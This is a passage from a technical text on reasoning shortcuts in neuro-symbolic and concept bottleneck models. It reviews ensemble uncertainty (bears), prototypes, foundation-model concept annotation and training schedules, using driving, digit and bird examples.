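Another way to save money is *active learning*, in which a model trains on a few annotated examples, people annotate the remaining examples it is least sure about, and the cycle repeats. This fails for reasoning shortcuts because a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights is usually confident about it, since nothing in its training has contradicted that reading.

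Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, solve this problem by training several extractors that agree on the labels but disagree on the concepts. Their method, bears, works as follows:

1. Train one extractor with the fixed rule in the usual way.
2. Train another from a new random start, with an extra reward for giving different concepts from the extractors already trained.
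3. Repeat until there are enough extractors (the experiments used between 5 and 20).
4. For each image, average the concept probabilities of all the extractors.
5. Treat a concept as ambiguous where the average is uncertain.

For an image x with label y, extractor number t tries to maximize

log pₜ(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(pₜ(C | x) ‖ p̄(C | x)) + γ₂ · H(pₜ(C | x)).

The first term rewards correct labels. In the second, p̄ is the average of all the extractors so far, including the new one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The third term, the entropy H, rewards the new extractor for being uncertain. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ balance the terms.

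For an image with only a pedestrian, the KL term is zero if both extractors confidently output "red light only". If the second instead confidently outputs "pedestrian only", the average gives each reading a probability of 0.5, and the KL term rises to log 2, the maximum for two extractors. Both still predict "stop", so the disagreement doesn't increase the label loss. For an image with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, an extractor that output anything other than "neither" would get the label wrong, because "neither" is the only combination that means "go". Extractors can therefore disagree without getting the label wrong only where the rule is ambiguous.

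Two extractors can be enough to expose an ambiguity if their outputs are opposite. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that there is no ambiguity, since all the extractors may have learned the same shortcut. In theory, capturing all the ambiguity could require one extractor for every map that fits the labels. BDD-OIA has an enormous number of such maps, and the researchers used 20 extractors. The weights also need tuning. If they are too small, the extractors converge on one shortcut, and if they are too large, the extractors differ but fit the labels poorly.

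The researchers tested bears on the task with digits from 0 to 4 and four training sums, which has two shortcuts. An ordinary DeepProbLog model read about 43% of the digits correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 69 percentage points on average. With bears, the gap fell to 37 points. The combined model was uncertain about every digit except 0, which the researchers count as correct. However, according to the paper's appendix, the training sums also fix the meaning of 1, so the model should not have been uncertain about it. In a real project, annotators would have labeled images of 1 unnecessarily because of that uncertainty.

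#### The test on Kandinsky patterns

To test whether using this uncertainty reduces the number of annotations needed, Marconato and colleagues used Kandinsky patterns, artificial images of colored shapes. Each example has three images with three objects each, and each object is a red, blue or yellow square, circle or triangle. The first two images share a pattern, such as "all three objects have the same color", and the model must decide whether the third follows it too.

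The labels don't fully determine which concepts a model learns, because the patterns depend only on whether objects match. A model can swap blue with yellow, or shapes with colors, and still predict the correct labels. One trained model inferred shape from color, classifying every red object as a square, every blue one as a circle and every yellow one as a triangle.

The researchers began by revealing the shape and color of ten red squares. This gave the model enough help to learn the task, but it didn't rule out the shortcut from color to shape, since a model with that shortcut also calls a red square a red square. A single red circle would have exposed it. In each round, they then revealed the shape and color of ten more objects, which they chose in one of three ways:

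| How the objects were chosen | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | Levels off at about 75% |
| By the uncertainty of a single model | Levels off at about 75% |
| By the uncertainty of a bears ensemble | Over 90% after 50 queries |

The training set contains 36,000 objects, so 50 queries reveal about 0.14% of the shapes and colors. A single model's uncertainty was no better than chance, as we would expect if the model is confident about its mistakes.

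The result is encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The annotations contained no mistakes because the true values came from the program that drew the images. The researchers had also cut out each object in advance, so the model didn't have to locate it. The comparison lacks a bears ensemble given randomly chosen annotations, so some of the gain may come from averaging several extractors rather than from choosing better annotations.

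The method reduces annotation but requires more computing. On the digit task, training the fifth extractor took 0.073 seconds per batch of images, compared with 0.011 seconds for an ordinary model, and a team has to train every member of the ensemble. The extra computing is worthwhile when the annotator is a radiologist, but it may not be when a crowd worker could answer the same question for about a cent.

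#### One network instead of an ensemble

NeSyDM (van Krieken et al., 2025) gets similar uncertainty from a single network. Most extractors treat the concepts in an image as independent, so they can't split the probability between "pedestrian only" and "red light only" without also giving some to "neither".

NeSyDM, a masked diffusion model, avoids this by starting with every concept hidden and uncovering them gradually, taking into account what it has already uncovered. For an ambiguous "stop" image, it could set "pedestrian" to "no" half of the time and then always set "red light" to "yes" in those cases. It is trained to recover hidden concepts and labels, and to keep the concepts as uncertain as the labels allow.

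According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM matches or beats bears in calibration and in recognizing concepts out of distribution. It also doesn't require choosing an ensemble size. But the Kandinsky experiment used bears, so it doesn't show how many annotations NeSyDM would save.

### A few examples of each concept

A team can also annotate a handful of typical examples and have the model compare everything else with them. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with *prototypes*. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. The prototype of a concept value is the average position of its annotated examples. If z is the position of a new image and μ_c is the prototype of value c, the probability of c is

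p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − μ_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − μ_c′‖²),

where the sum runs over all the possible values c′ of that concept. For example, if the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for "pedestrian" and 3 to the one for "no pedestrian", the probability of a pedestrian is about 0.88.

The annotated examples also influence how the model learns from images without annotations. When a label requires a change in the concepts, the image moves mainly towards prototypes that are already close to it. If several readings would all give "stop", training favors the one that the image resembles. Annotated examples have no such direct effect on unannotated images in an ordinary network. However, an image that starts near the wrong prototype may end up even closer to it.

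The researchers compared prototypes with ordinary pretraining on the same annotated examples. For digits and shapes, the pretraining also used over 150 altered copies of those examples. The scores below are concept F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, and all were obtained with DeepProbLog.

| Task | Annotated examples | Labels only | Pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
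| Shapes and colors | 9 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 126 images | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The prototypes themselves make a large difference on digits, but on shapes and colors nearly all of the gain comes from having annotated examples at all, probably because one red square looks much like another.

The driving result is poor. The score averages 0.16 and varies between runs by about as much (± 0.15), though the paper presents it as a clear improvement. A model at that level couldn't be trusted to report a pedestrian. The prototypes did reduce the merging of different concepts into one, from 0.82 to 0.35 on a measure where 0 means no merging.

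The 126 images needed 2,646 judgments, which would cost about $33 at the assumed crowd rates. A driving project could afford many more annotations, so the experiment shows how prototypes perform with very few, not the best they can do.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that one example per concept value can rule out as many shortcuts as annotating that value wherever it occurs. The proof assumes that all images with the same value lie closest to the same prototype, whatever else is in them. This is plausible for separate digits. But in a camera frame, a pedestrian may be far away, half hidden or next to a red light, so the assumption already includes much of what the model was meant to learn from the annotations.

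The annotations should also cover every value of a concept. When one shape or color had no example, the concept F1 score fell from 0.90–0.94 to 0.64–0.73, depending on the kind of predictor. When two had none, it was 0.41–0.55. The method can estimate the position of a missing prototype only if at least two other values of the same concept have examples. A yes-or-no concept has only two values, so a team needs an example of each, and for rare concepts it has to search for the positive one.

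A later method, Soft-PNet, needs the same amount of annotation as Andolfi and Giunchiglia's approach but less engineering. Their approach needs a training objective designed for each task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* replaces this with a general procedure that lists the concept combinations consistent with the label, scores them by their closeness to the prototypes and trains the network towards the best ones. If two digits add up to 10, for instance, there are nine candidate pairs, and the prototypes help to pick one. With one annotated example per digit, Soft-PNet classified 96% of the digits correctly in a task with restricted sums, compared with 27% for a similar method without prototypes. It also cut the training time per pass through the data by up to half compared with the earlier prototype method. It was tested only on digits and simple shapes, so these results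 don't change the conclusions about driving.

### Substitutes for concept annotations

Several methods are designed to remove shortcuts without concept annotations. We can see how much they differ by applying the count from the previous section to the car example. As before, the training images include all four combinations of pedestrian and red light, and the totals include the intended map.

| Method | What it needs | Maps that fit | Maps that fail in the ambulance |
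|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Nothing more | 27 | 15 |
| Several tasks at once | Labels for the ambulance's rule | 4 | 0 |
| Separate processing | A way to separate the objects | 1 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | A second network and more computing | 6 | 4 |
| Entropy penalty | An extra term in training | No guaranteed reduction | No guaranteed reduction |

**Several tasks at once.** Each extra task rules out the maps that get its labels wrong, so the choice of task matters. In an example from the survey by Marconato and colleagues, a model is trained on two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If it must also predict whether the first digit is greater, it can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and get every answer right. The survey recommends adding the product instead and states that only the intended reading then remains. That can't be true for these two pairs alone, because a model that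 swaps 4 with 5 gets the same sum and product. The sum, product and comparison together do fix all four digits. Labels for extra tasks also cost money, but a driver's decision may be much cheaper to record than 21 concepts.

**Processing each object separately** stops the model from mixing up the concepts of different objects, but it can still misread every object in the same way, for example by swapping blue with yellow throughout the Kandinsky patterns. In street scenes, separating the objects means either drawing boxes around them by hand, which adds annotation work, or using an object detector, which makes its own mistakes.

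**Reconstruction** requires a second network to rebuild the image from the concepts and from separate information about style, such as handwriting. If the extractor gives the same output for a pedestrian and a red light, the second network has no information about which to draw. This rules out the faulty extractor in the car example. But it doesn't rule out a map that gives each combination of concepts its own output, however wrong the names are. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to permute the three "stop" combinations, and four of these would make the ambulance drive on when there is a pedestrian. Rebuilding a whole street scene is also far harder than rebuilding a digit.

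*Contrastive learning* has a similar effect and is easier to train. It rewards the model for assigning the same concepts to two altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images. The method comes with no guarantee, and the alterations must not change what the image shows.

**Entropy penalties** push the model to use all the concept values about equally often across a batch of images. A "pedestrian" output that never switches on would incur a penalty. The method takes little effort, but it can't detect when two concepts are swapped, because both outputs still switch on. It can also do harm when a concept is rare, since a model shouldn't report pedestrians in half of all images if they appear in only a tenth. Unlike bears, which looks for uncertainty about each image, an entropy penalty can be low even when the model is completely certain about every image, as long as its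 answers vary.

Designers can sometimes edit the rule as well. If they add that a red and a green light are never on together, a model that recognizes green lights can no longer predict a red light when a pedestrian steps out in front of a green light. This helps only if the training data include such scenes, and some rules, such as addition, cannot be edited this way.

None of these substitutes has solved the driving task, BDD-OIA. The survey compares ten methods, including concept supervision and prototypes. Four had been tried on BDD-OIA, and none removed all the shortcuts. The other six had not been tested on it.

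Cheap methods may be most useful alongside a few annotations. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this on a task with eight training sums: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. They annotated every 4 and every 9. On paper, that is enough. If 4 is correct, the sums fix 6 and 8, which in turn fix 0 and 2, and the same reasoning leads from 9 to all the odd digits. The concept F1 scores show that training did not always find this solution:

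| Added to the labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Every 4 and 9 annotated | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Prototypes from ten annotated digits | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With the annotations alone, DeepProbLog scored so low that it can't even have learned to read the 4s and 9s. The annotations were sufficient, but the model had converged on a solution that didn't fit them. Adding the entropy penalty fixed this for two of the three predictors. The exception, Semantic Loss, scored 0.22, about what a model would get for reading two digits out of ten correctly. In implementations of this task, it predicts the label with an extra learned layer, so the label can be right even when the predicted digits don't sum to it. Before paying for more annotations, a team should therefore check whether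 the model fits the ones it already has.

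## Foundation models in place of human annotators

At the rates assumed earlier, a crowd worker costs $12.50 per thousand concept annotations. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) got annotations for $0.14 per thousand from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. At that price, annotating every concept in the driving dataset BDD-OIA would cost about $47 instead of $4,200.

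A *foundation model*, such as GPT-4.1, has very broad training and many possible uses. In most published comparisons, concepts learned from these models' annotations are much less accurate than those learned from human annotations, though a few hundred human annotations can recover much of the lost accuracy.

### How the pipeline works

The usual pipeline has three steps:

1. A language model proposes concepts. Given the name of a bird species, for example, it lists features that would help someone recognize the bird, such as "black wing". Designers can supply their own list instead.
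2. A *vision-language model*, which handles both images and text, scores or labels every training image for every concept.
3. The designers train a concept bottleneck model on the result. Its extractor learns to reproduce the vision-language model's answers, and its decision layer learns to predict the label from them.

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, distinguishes between choosing the concepts and detecting them in the data. Here the language model chooses the concepts and the vision-language model detects them, and either step can fail even when the other works. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that a language model had proposed the concept "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show.

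The pipeline goes back to label-free concept bottleneck models, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023. ("Label-free" refers to the concepts, as training still needs the final labels.) Their second step uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image x and a phrase t into two lists of numbers, E(x) and E(t), and the concept's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

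score = E(x) · E(t) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(t)‖).

A high score means that the phrase suits the image, not necessarily that the concept is present. An image of an empty crossing could score well for "pedestrian" because captions of crossings often mention pedestrians. The extractor would then learn an input shortcut from its annotator.

Later versions changed the second step. LaBo (2023) has no extractor of its own and passes CLIP's scores straight to the decision layer. VLG-CBM (2024) uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text descriptions, to detect which concepts are present and draw a box around each one.

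Some of these models can ignore the concepts altogether. A label-free model uses one matrix, W₁, to turn the image features f(x) into concept scores and another, W₂, to turn the scores into a prediction. The prediction is W₂W₁f(x), and because the two matrices multiply into one, a model with enough concepts can behave like an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave such models random strings of letters as concepts, and the models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a dataset with 100 classes. To prevent this, the researchers add a nonlinear step inside the extractor so that the matrices no longer merge. The choice of concepts then affects accuracy, but this step does not ensure that the concept predictions are correct.

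### Starting from the network's own features

A list of concepts drawn up in advance may omit something the task requires. De Santis and colleagues therefore train an ordinary network on the labels first and take the concepts from what it has learned. They call the result a Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model. It takes four steps to build:

1. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first network's features a as a list of numbers h, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the features as â. Training minimizes ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|, where the second term pushes the numbers towards zero. Ideally, each number then responds to one concept.
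2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate one of these numbers and ten that don't, and ask it to name the difference.
3. Have GPT-4.1 annotate up to 1,000 images for each named concept, in grids of 25.
4. Train a new concept layer on these annotations, on top of the original network, followed by a decision layer that uses few concepts.

The third step is needed because GPT-4.1's names are only guesses. A number it names "pedestrian" might respond to crossings instead, so the researchers train on new annotations of the named concept rather than on the number itself.

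The decision layer was limited so that about five concepts accounted for at least 95% of a prediction on average. The model correctly classified 73.7% of bird photographs and 72.8% of skin lesions, compared with 76.7% and 79.4% for the original network. It beat the earlier pipelines in the comparison on every dataset.

This approach could help expose input shortcuts. If a network relies on a hospital's mark, the mark might appear in the list of concepts. But the list can contain only what the network has learned. A car network trained on "stop" and "go" doesn't have to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, so "pedestrian" may never appear. Designers who need that concept would have to add it themselves and check that the network's features can support it.

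Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, also start from a sparse autoencoder but keep only a few dozen concepts. They add concepts one at a time, choosing each to explain where the small model still disagrees with the original network, and name them last. They recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. They also warn that the model may use a well-named concept for the wrong reason.

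### How the annotations compare with people's

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested the annotations directly on three datasets. The first has artificial images of colored shapes with 42 concepts, and the task is to spot a red pill-shaped object. The second has photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict gender from 39 other features. The third has the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Debole and colleagues gave every method the concept list from the reference annotations, so the tests measured only how well the models detected concepts.

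The table shows precision (the share of reported concepts that are present) followed by recall (the share of present concepts that the model reports). LLaVA is a small model that answers questions about images.

| Annotating model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

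The poor results on shapes are surprising, since the concepts are simple colors and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images are too unlike the photographs the models were trained on. Images from an unusual camera or a medical scanner might cause the same problem.

Grounding DINO's result on birds may be inflated. According to De Santis and colleagues, the original VLG-CBM searches for a concept only in images of the classes that the concept belongs to. The reference annotations for birds are also assigned by species, so a detector used this way gets much of the answer from the species label.

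The researchers then trained a concept bottleneck model on each kind of annotation. Each cell of the next table shows the F1 score for the labels, followed by a score for the concepts, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the concepts | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference annotations | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free model) | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
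| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76, 0.31 | 0.97, 0.38 | 0.27, 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.43 |

The label-free model predicts the labels about as well as the model trained on reference annotations, but its concepts are far worse on all three datasets. On the face dataset, every model predicts the label almost perfectly, however bad its concepts are. Label accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the reference annotations.

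The 2025 paper's concept scores seem to be areas under the precision-recall curve, although the paper describes them as areas under the ROC curve. Guessing scores 0.5 on the ROC measure, so most of the foundation-model results would be worse than guessing. *Concepts Worth Having*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), reports the ROC measure for the same kinds of model and gets higher values, such as 0.72 instead of 0.31 for the label-free model on shapes. On the precision-recall measure, guessing scores about as much as the share of concepts that are present. That share is 14% for shapes, so LLaVA's annotations there were no better than guesses. On birds, the label-free model's ROC score in the later paper is only 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, yet the model identifies the species about as well as the one with reference annotations.

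The study calls its reference annotations "expert", but crowd workers provided the ones for birds, so it doesn't test how a foundation model compares with a radiologist. It also restricts each method to the reference list of concepts, whereas the original versions used up to ten thousand and predicted bird species more accurately. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list may simply let through more information about the label, even if the concepts are meaningless. A revised version in the journal *Machine Learning* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) has the same main conclusions.

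In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar gap. A classifier built on CLIP's scores identified 76% of birds correctly, but its concept accuracy was 24%. (Random answers to yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time, so this must be a stricter measure.) One cause was that CLIP tends to give a bird's main color to all its parts. A red bird with black wings, for instance, might score highly for "red wing". This error could still help identify the species, because it happens the same way for every bird of that species.

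### Adding a few human labels

Selvaraj and colleagues' repair is *semi-supervised*, combining a few human concept labels with many images that have none. It adds a learned correction to CLIP's scores and trains the model to predict the class, match the human labels where they exist, and give similar concept scores to images of the same class but different scores to images of different classes. On birds, concept accuracy rose from 24% to 64%, and class accuracy from 76% to 81%. On images of white blood cells, where the concepts come from pathologists, concept accuracy rose from 43% to 64%.

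The third part of the training would be harmful in the car example. Images with only a pedestrian and images with only a red light both belong to the "stop" class, so the method would make their concept scores more similar. This would encourage the confusion that the annotations were meant to prevent. The method suits bird species, whose members mostly share the same features, but not labels that can be true for different reasons.

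*Concepts Worth Having* describes a repair without this assumption. It keeps the vision-language model's way of arranging images, in which similar images are close together, but replaces its answers about concepts with human ones. If z and z′ are the positions of two images, their similarity is

k(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where α and ρ are fitted to the data. A statistical method called a Gaussian process uses these similarities to predict the concepts in a new image, giving more weight to annotated images that are close to it. If there are none nearby, the prediction is uncertain, which tells the researchers what to annotate next.

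The experiment began with 40 annotated images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The table gives the concept F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, when CLIP is used to arrange the images.

| Dataset | Share of images annotated | Best model without human labels | Hybrid | Ordinary model, all images annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
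| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The hybrid's confidence was also much closer to its accuracy. Its calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the models without human labels.

The skin lesion result is less relevant to medicine than it looks, because the seven "concepts" are types of lesion and the label is whether the lesion is malignant. The annotators were therefore recording the diagnosis itself, not the signs that lead to it. For the car, the hybrid would depend on whether the model places street scenes with a pedestrian close together. If it places scenes at the same junction closer together than scenes with pedestrians, the annotations could spread to the wrong images.

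### Whether newer models settle the matter

CLIP dates from 2021, so it is not a fair test of current foundation models. De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the bird photographs, using 293 concepts and 25 images per concept, and compared its answers with the original crowd workers' labels.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| 25 images at once and the concept's name | 65.9% |
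| The same, plus 25 example images of the concept | 69.5% |
| One image at a time, plus the examples | 74.0% |

The true accuracy may be higher, because each human label came from a single untrained worker and some concepts, such as "red belly" and "rufous belly", are hard to tell apart. Asking about one image at a time worked best but required 25 times as many requests. For ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, the researchers estimate that this method would raise the cost from $370 to $9,250.

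In a related test, GPT-4.1 marked a concept as present in about 20% of the images that lacked it according to human labels. At that rate, most detections of a rare concept would be false. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 street images contain a pedestrian, the model would correctly detect pedestrians in at most 100 images and falsely detect them in about 180 of the other 900.

To test whether bad examples mislead the annotator, the researchers replaced 5 of the 25 example images with images of a second concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly reported the first concept in 23.2% of images that showed only the second, compared with 19.8% of other images without the first. The researchers consider this difference negligible, but only 293 images showed the second concept but not the first, so the data are also consistent with a true difference of eight percentage points.

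The evidence is weaker in expert domains. On skin lesions, the Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model's concepts matched GPT-4.1's annotations with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, and 0.67 for the worst tenth of the concepts. But the researchers had no dermatologists' annotations to compare with, so this shows only that a network can learn GPT-4.1's answers, which may be wrong. The choice of annotator also matters. With InternVL3.5, a large open-source model, the corresponding figure for birds fell from 0.90 to 0.74.

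GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and its 74% is probably well below what the best current models could achieve. But a designer can't infer from a model's general ability how well it recognizes particular findings in a particular hospital's scans. The designer can measure this fairly cheaply by having experts annotate a few hundred of the same images. If the model makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen judgments, its error rate on similar ones is probably below 1%. The sample should also include extra images of rare situations, since a random sample may contain none.

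### Errors that the annotator and the model share

For verification, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes. Debole and colleagues warn that a foundation model's defects may carry over to a model trained on its annotations.

Suppose an annotating model misses 5% of pedestrians. If it misses them at random, the extractor has no pattern to copy, and with enough images it will mostly learn the correct concept. On a test set labeled by the same annotator, the extractor will disagree with about 5% of the annotations for images with pedestrians. Someone who checks these disagreements will find the annotator's mistakes.

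Suppose the 5% that the annotator misses are all people in dark clothing at night. The extractor can learn this pattern and report no pedestrian in those images. Because the annotator also labeled the test set, the extractor can get a perfect score while missing every such person. More annotations from the same model would reinforce the error.

Shared errors also undermine backup systems. Two independent detectors that each miss 5% of pedestrians will both miss a given pedestrian 0.25% of the time. If both learned from the same annotator, they could miss the same 5%, which is 20 times as many people.

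A formal proof can fail in the same way. If the network that defines "pedestrian" for the proof learned from the same annotations as the car's own extractor, neither will recognize the person in dark clothing. The requirement to stop then doesn't apply to that image, and the proof succeeds even though the car would drive on.

The safest approach is to have a foundation model annotate the training images and people annotate the test images. A second foundation model is a weaker substitute for the human annotators, since it may have been trained on much of the same data as the first and make the same mistakes.

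### When the model chooses the concepts and the label

A foundation model can also do the whole task itself. Given a street scene, it might detect a red light and predict that the car should stop, with no separate extractor or fixed rule. It is still unknown whether reasoning shortcuts occur in such models.

The survey by Marconato and colleagues gives a reason for optimism about foundation models. To match huge numbers of images with their captions, a model probably has to distinguish basic concepts such as color and shape. Its early training may therefore work like concept supervision combined with training on many tasks, two of the more effective remedies for reasoning shortcuts. Training on many captions about pedestrians and many about red lights pushes a model to distinguish the two far more than training on only the labels "stop" and "go".

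However, the survey describes a result by Stein and colleagues (2025) that resembles a reasoning shortcut. They prompted language models to produce the concepts for a task and a program to compute the answer from them. The models sometimes produced concepts that didn't match the input but still led to accurate answers, which the researchers call *symbol hallucinations*. The cause differs from that of a reasoning shortcut because there is no fixed rule whose ambiguity the model could exploit. The counting theorem doesn't apply, since it requires a known rule and a separate extractor.

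An older line of research uses the term "reasoning shortcut" differently. In 2019, Jiang and Bansal studied questions that require two steps. The survey's example asks for the birthplace of the author of *The Lord of the Rings* and mentions that the city is in the Orange Free State. A model should first identify J. R. R. Tolkien and then find his birthplace, Bloemfontein. But it can also pick Bloemfontein because the text mentions it near "Orange Free State", without identifying the author. Here the concepts may be right and the reasoning wrong, so the closest parallel is a joint reasoning shortcut, in which a model learns its own decision rule. Nobody has yet made that connection precise.

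Designers can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking the foundation model only for the concepts and having an ordinary program apply the rule. They can then compare the concepts with human annotations and change the rule without retraining anything. If they never train the model on "stop" and "go", the ambiguity of those labels can't push it towards a shortcut. Fine-tuning it on those labels to improve its driving decisions could bring the problem back, so they would need to check the concepts again.

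## Training a model on concept annotations

Training uses concept annotations, whether they come from people or a foundation model, through an extra term in the *loss*, the number that training minimizes. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) describes direct concept supervision as the most reliable way to get a model to learn the right concepts, though a costly one. This supervision can still fail if the extra term has too little weight, or if there are few annotations and the model settles on a wrong solution before they have much effect.

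### The loss

For an image x with label y, the usual loss is

loss = −log p(y | x) − λ Σ log p(Cᵢ = gᵢ | x),

where the sum runs over the concepts i that annotators recorded for that image, gᵢ is the recorded value, and λ is the weight of the concepts relative to the label. A concept without an annotation adds nothing to the sum, so a training set can mix fully annotated images, partly annotated ones and images with only a label.

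Recall the two extractors that both make "stop" 92% likely, one with 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the other with the reverse. For a frame with a pedestrian and no red light, their label losses are the same but their concept losses are very different:

| Extractor | Label loss | Concept loss | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a red light | 0.08 | 3.91 | 4.00 | 0.12 |
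| Reports a pedestrian | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Setting λ = 1 strongly favors the correct extractor during training, but λ = 0.01 favors it so slightly that other influences on training can outweigh the effect.

### Three training schedules

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training a concept bottleneck model, which differ in what the decision layer learns from.

In the *independent* schedule, designers train the extractor on the images and their concept annotations, train the decision layer separately on the true concepts, and then join the two. The decision layer learns how the true concepts relate to the label, so flaws in the extractor can't affect its training. In use, however, it receives the extractor's predictions, which contain errors that were absent from its training data.

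The *sequential* schedule trains the extractor first, then trains the decision layer on the extractor's predictions. The decision layer can adapt, for instance by relying less on a concept that the extractor often gets wrong. It can also learn to use any extra information in the predictions, a problem called leakage.

In the *joint* schedule, both parts train together on the combined loss, so errors in the predicted label also change the extractor. This tends to improve label predictions, but it also favors changes that make the concepts more useful for predicting the label and less faithful to their names.

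The results on bird photographs show the trade-off. The last two rows are networks without a bottleneck of concepts, for comparison.

| Training | Species wrong | Concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Labels only | 17.5% | – |
| Concepts as a separate output | 16.2% | – |

The network in the last row predicts the concepts alongside the species, but the species prediction doesn't pass through them. It was the most accurate of all, so concept annotations can improve a model's label predictions even without a bottleneck. But it is the wrong design for verification, because a driving model built this way could predict "pedestrian" perfectly while basing its decision to stop on something else.

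The independent schedule does best when a person corrects the concepts while the model is in use, because its decision layer was trained on true concept values. Corrections were harder in the joint bird model, whose decision layer received raw scores instead of probabilities. No raw score clearly means "definitely present", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores (and the 5th for "absent"). When they gave the decision layer probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

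If the rule is fixed, as in the car, there is no decision layer to train, so the independent and sequential schedules are the same. Both train the extractor on annotations alone and then apply the rule. Marconato and colleagues included this version in their 2023 driving experiment to stop the two kinds of supervision from interfering with each other. This design is probably the easiest to verify, since a checker can test the extractor and the rule separately. But it doesn't use images that have only a label, which are usually the majority.

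### Choosing the weight

Joint training ignores the concepts at λ = 0 and approaches the sequential schedule as λ grows large. Koh and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best label accuracy among those that still had high concept accuracy on validation data. They chose λ = 1 for the knee x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds.

These weights differ less in effect than they appear to, because the loss adds a term for each concept. With 112 bird concepts, a weight of 0.01 each comes to 1.12 in total, compared with 10 for the ten knee findings. A weight copied from another project can therefore be badly wrong if that project had a different number of concepts. The concept term also shrinks when fewer images are annotated. If only 1% of the images have annotations, it is a hundredth of the size it would be if all of them did, so the designers need a larger λ or have to show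 the annotated images more often.

One can test whether the weight is too low by giving the trained model the true concepts and seeing whether its labels improve. When Koh and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 for the knee x-rays, replacing the predicted findings with the radiologists' made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The decision layer had evidently learned to use something other than the named findings.

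### Birds on the wrong background

The same paper describes an early experiment on whether concept supervision resists an input shortcut. The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, the researchers shuffled which background went with which species, so all robins might appear on grassy plains instead.

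| Training | Species wrong, original photographs | Species wrong, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models did worse on ordinary photographs but clearly better when the background was misleading. The schedule made almost no difference. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds, and the background predicts "black wings" less well than it predicts the species.

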